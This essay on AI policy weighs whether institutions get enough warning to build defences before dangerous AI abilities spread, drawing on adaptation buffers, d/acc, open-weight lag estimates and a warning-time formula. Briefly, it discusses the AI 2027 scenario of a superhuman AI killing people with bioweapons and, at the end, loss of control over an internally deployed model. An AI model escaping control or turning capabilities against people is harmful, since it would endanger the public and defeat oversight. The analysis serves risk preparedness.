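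Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis predictor made by the health software company Epic shows why caution is sensible. It worked well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

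They also warn against confusing availability with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

This view requires little forecasting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". If an ability takes decades to change an industry, a regulator can watch how people use it before acting, and a sudden rise on a benchmark causes the regulator very little difficulty. But this reasoning applies only to harms that come from widespread use.

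### Building defences before an ability spreads

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what institutions can do with the time they have. They divide the path to damage into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the rest through avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a company can protect itself against fraudulent emails by hiding its staff's contact details (avoidance), training staff to spot fakes (defence), and planting false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

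To adapt, people repeatedly forecast a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. This cycle can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a safeguard designed around today's models will take effect only after newer models have replaced them. They advise institutions to decide now how to respond to specific abilities that models do not yet have.

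In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to adapt the "adaptation buffer". It runs from a clear forecast that AI will have a dangerous ability until that ability spreads to people who would misuse it. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A model that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be matched on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner argues that governments trying to block a dangerous ability forever would need ever more intrusive controls, which would work less and less well. She thinks they should instead use the buffer, which they can lengthen by delaying the spread or forecasting earlier.

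Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build defences faster. His *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) gives rough numbers for one such defence, against airborne diseases. Better indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune responses 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles from spreading. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough, but a tenfold cut would not.

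Buterin, the leading advocate of faster defence, found one criticism most compelling. Critics said that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, building defences is not enough, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin's first answer is legal liability for users, developers and the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proves too weak, he would want a way to buy time by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, large AI chips might run only if three international bodies approve them each week.

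### When one attacker is enough

A slow spread through the economy does not protect against a harm that one capable user can cause. As Toner describes the worry, AI could make it much easier to release a new pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, some groups would certainly try, nobody can reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner accepts these claims but rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

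Defences that work well against ordinary crime can fail against attacks whose damage can't be undone. Suppose they stop 99% of serious attempts, and attackers make 30 independent attempts. The defences prevent nearly all the damage if each success means a stolen database, but if a single success is catastrophic, they still leave a 26% chance of catastrophe.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools that anyone could download have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, but they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. An attacker who wants a biological weapon still needs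 materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can tighten control over each. They argue that restricting AI models would gain only a few months because freely available models are so close behind.

Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and software defences improved afterwards. That precedent is reassuring about harms that people can repair, but nobody can count on learning from a first engineered pandemic in the same way. For biology, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on the physical obstacles.

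Buterin's reply concerns a different attacker, the superhuman AI in the scenario *AI 2027* that kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the best AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best can put sensors and air filters in buildings. These defences need not be perfect, since a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. The same risk would be less likely to deter a terrorist group with nothing to lose. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and he thinks superintelligence in ten years would be less risky than in three.

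Toner does not promise that buffers will be long enough, and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. In the framework of Bernardi and colleagues, remedy cannot help with irreversible harm, so avoidance and defence must be ready before the first capable attacker is. The practical disagreement is then over how many months of warning there are.

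### How much warning a trend gives

For an ability that depends on the length of task an AI can complete, a simple estimate is

warning time = doubling time × log₂(k) + lag.

Here k is the horizon the ability requires divided by today's best horizon. The lag is the time between the first frontier model with the ability and when people who would misuse that ability get access to it.

An ability that requires a time horizon 16 times as long as today's is four doublings away. A frontier model will reach it in 28 months if horizons double every seven months, or in about 14 if they double every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate. A fourfold jump would remove two of the four doublings, halving either figure. The table compares these times with a 24-month schedule for building a defence. It assumes that any jump comes on the day work on the defence starts and that open-weight models follow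 six months behind the frontier.

| Doubling time | Fourfold jump | Months until a frontier model has the ability | Defence ready by then? | Months until an open-weight model has it | Defence ready by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | No | 28 | 4 months early | 34 | 10 months early |
| 7 months | Yes | 14 | 10 months late | 20 | 4 months late |
| 3.6 months | No | 14 | 10 months late | 20 | 4 months late |
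| 3.6 months | Yes | 7 | 17 months late | 13 | 11 months late |

Steady progress at the faster pace leaves almost exactly as little time as a large jump at the old pace.

Either of Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer can close the four-month gap in the third row. Companies could delay wide access by another four months, or forecasters could warn one doubling earlier, when the ability is still 32 times beyond the best models. An earlier warning restricts nobody, but it works only if forecasters estimate the pace correctly. In spring 2026 the median expert's forecast still implied a doubling time of about seven months. A planner who relied on it would have expected the defence to be ready ten months early, although it was on course to be four months late.

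Defenders can also use AI to work faster. If AI cut the time needed to build a defence from 24 months to 12, then in every row the defence would be ready before open-weight models had the ability, though only a month before in the last row. AI can speed up the writing of secure software, but it can do much less to shorten the time needed to pass a law, train hospital staff or fit air filters in a million buildings.

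The formula also works only if someone knows what horizon a dangerous ability requires, and nobody has measured that for designing a pathogen. The lag can disappear if, as Toner warns, a new technique suddenly makes models people already have much better at hacking.

### How fast abilities reach everyone

The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model takes to match an earlier frontier score. On 3 December the figure was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo.

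These averages may understate the lag. Epoch's four-month average corresponds to a gap of eight points on its index, which the frontier would take nearly seven months to cover at its recent pace of 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to what these models can do in unfamiliar work.

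*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for a very different skill, checking the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

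Open-weight models' lag of six or seven months leaves little time to prepare for something like the Zero Energy result. At that lag, an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by March or April 2027. An organisation that first learned of the danger from AISI's December report would have about four months before anyone could run such a model without a company's safeguards.

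### How fast institutions move

Businesses have taken up AI much more slowly than its abilities have grown. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, though the figures count firms that use AI at all and don't measure how much they rely on it.

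Legislation is slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024. The Commission's powers to evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their developers began on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. That was 63 months after the proposal and 24 months after the Act became law. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 2026, the longest measured time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours, almost 700-fold.

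Institutions can move much faster when someone has already prepared the defence. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward their own switch to newer, post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027, which gives them at most seven months. They could set that date because the American standards agency NIST had published the standards in 2024, after a selection process it began in 2016 to prepare for quantum computers.

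That is good evidence for building defences that work whatever the source of the threat. But two AI companies with expert staff are an easy case, and a hospital with old equipment will take longer. Switching later also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded and may one day be able to read.

### Which harms left enough time

From 2024 to 2026, the pace left time to adapt to most harms that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or the careless use of AI in hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that American unemployment was below 5%, with employment and wages rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But their first essay mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

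The slow spread of AI protects institutions less when individuals can adopt it without waiting for an employer to reorganise. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of AI agents do theoretical research in five fields. Within weeks, the agents produced more than the two researchers could review in several months. Journals that receive such work have to handle it whether or not they have adopted AI themselves.

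For cyberattacks, whether there was time to adapt depended on how quickly the defender could act. A software company that can fix a flaw within weeks had time to respond, as did anyone who could replace vulnerable cryptography within months. A defence that takes two years could not be finished in a six- or seven-month lag unless someone had started it well before a model showed the ability. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

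An earlier warning came for biological weapons in February 2025, when OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as the start of an adaptation buffer. OpenAI raised its official rating of the danger before the end of that year. Even with the longest estimated lag, ten months, open-weight models would have caught up by October 2026, 20 months after the warning. A defence that took 24 months to build would have been four months late even if work had begun on the day of the warning. The estimate is rough, because nobody measured that lag on biology and OpenAI's rating was partly a precaution. The physical difficulty of making a weapon, rather than the pace of AI progress, may have provided the missing four months.

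Governments also failed to use much of the time they had. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged that preparations for catastrophic risks were "on track". In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and say there has yet to be concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

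Loss of control over a very capable AI leaves the least time to adapt, because it can happen without an outside attacker or a release. The lag in the formula is then zero, and the warning time ends when a company starts using the model internally, possibly months before the public hears of it. Toner does not expect adaptation buffers to help much in this case.
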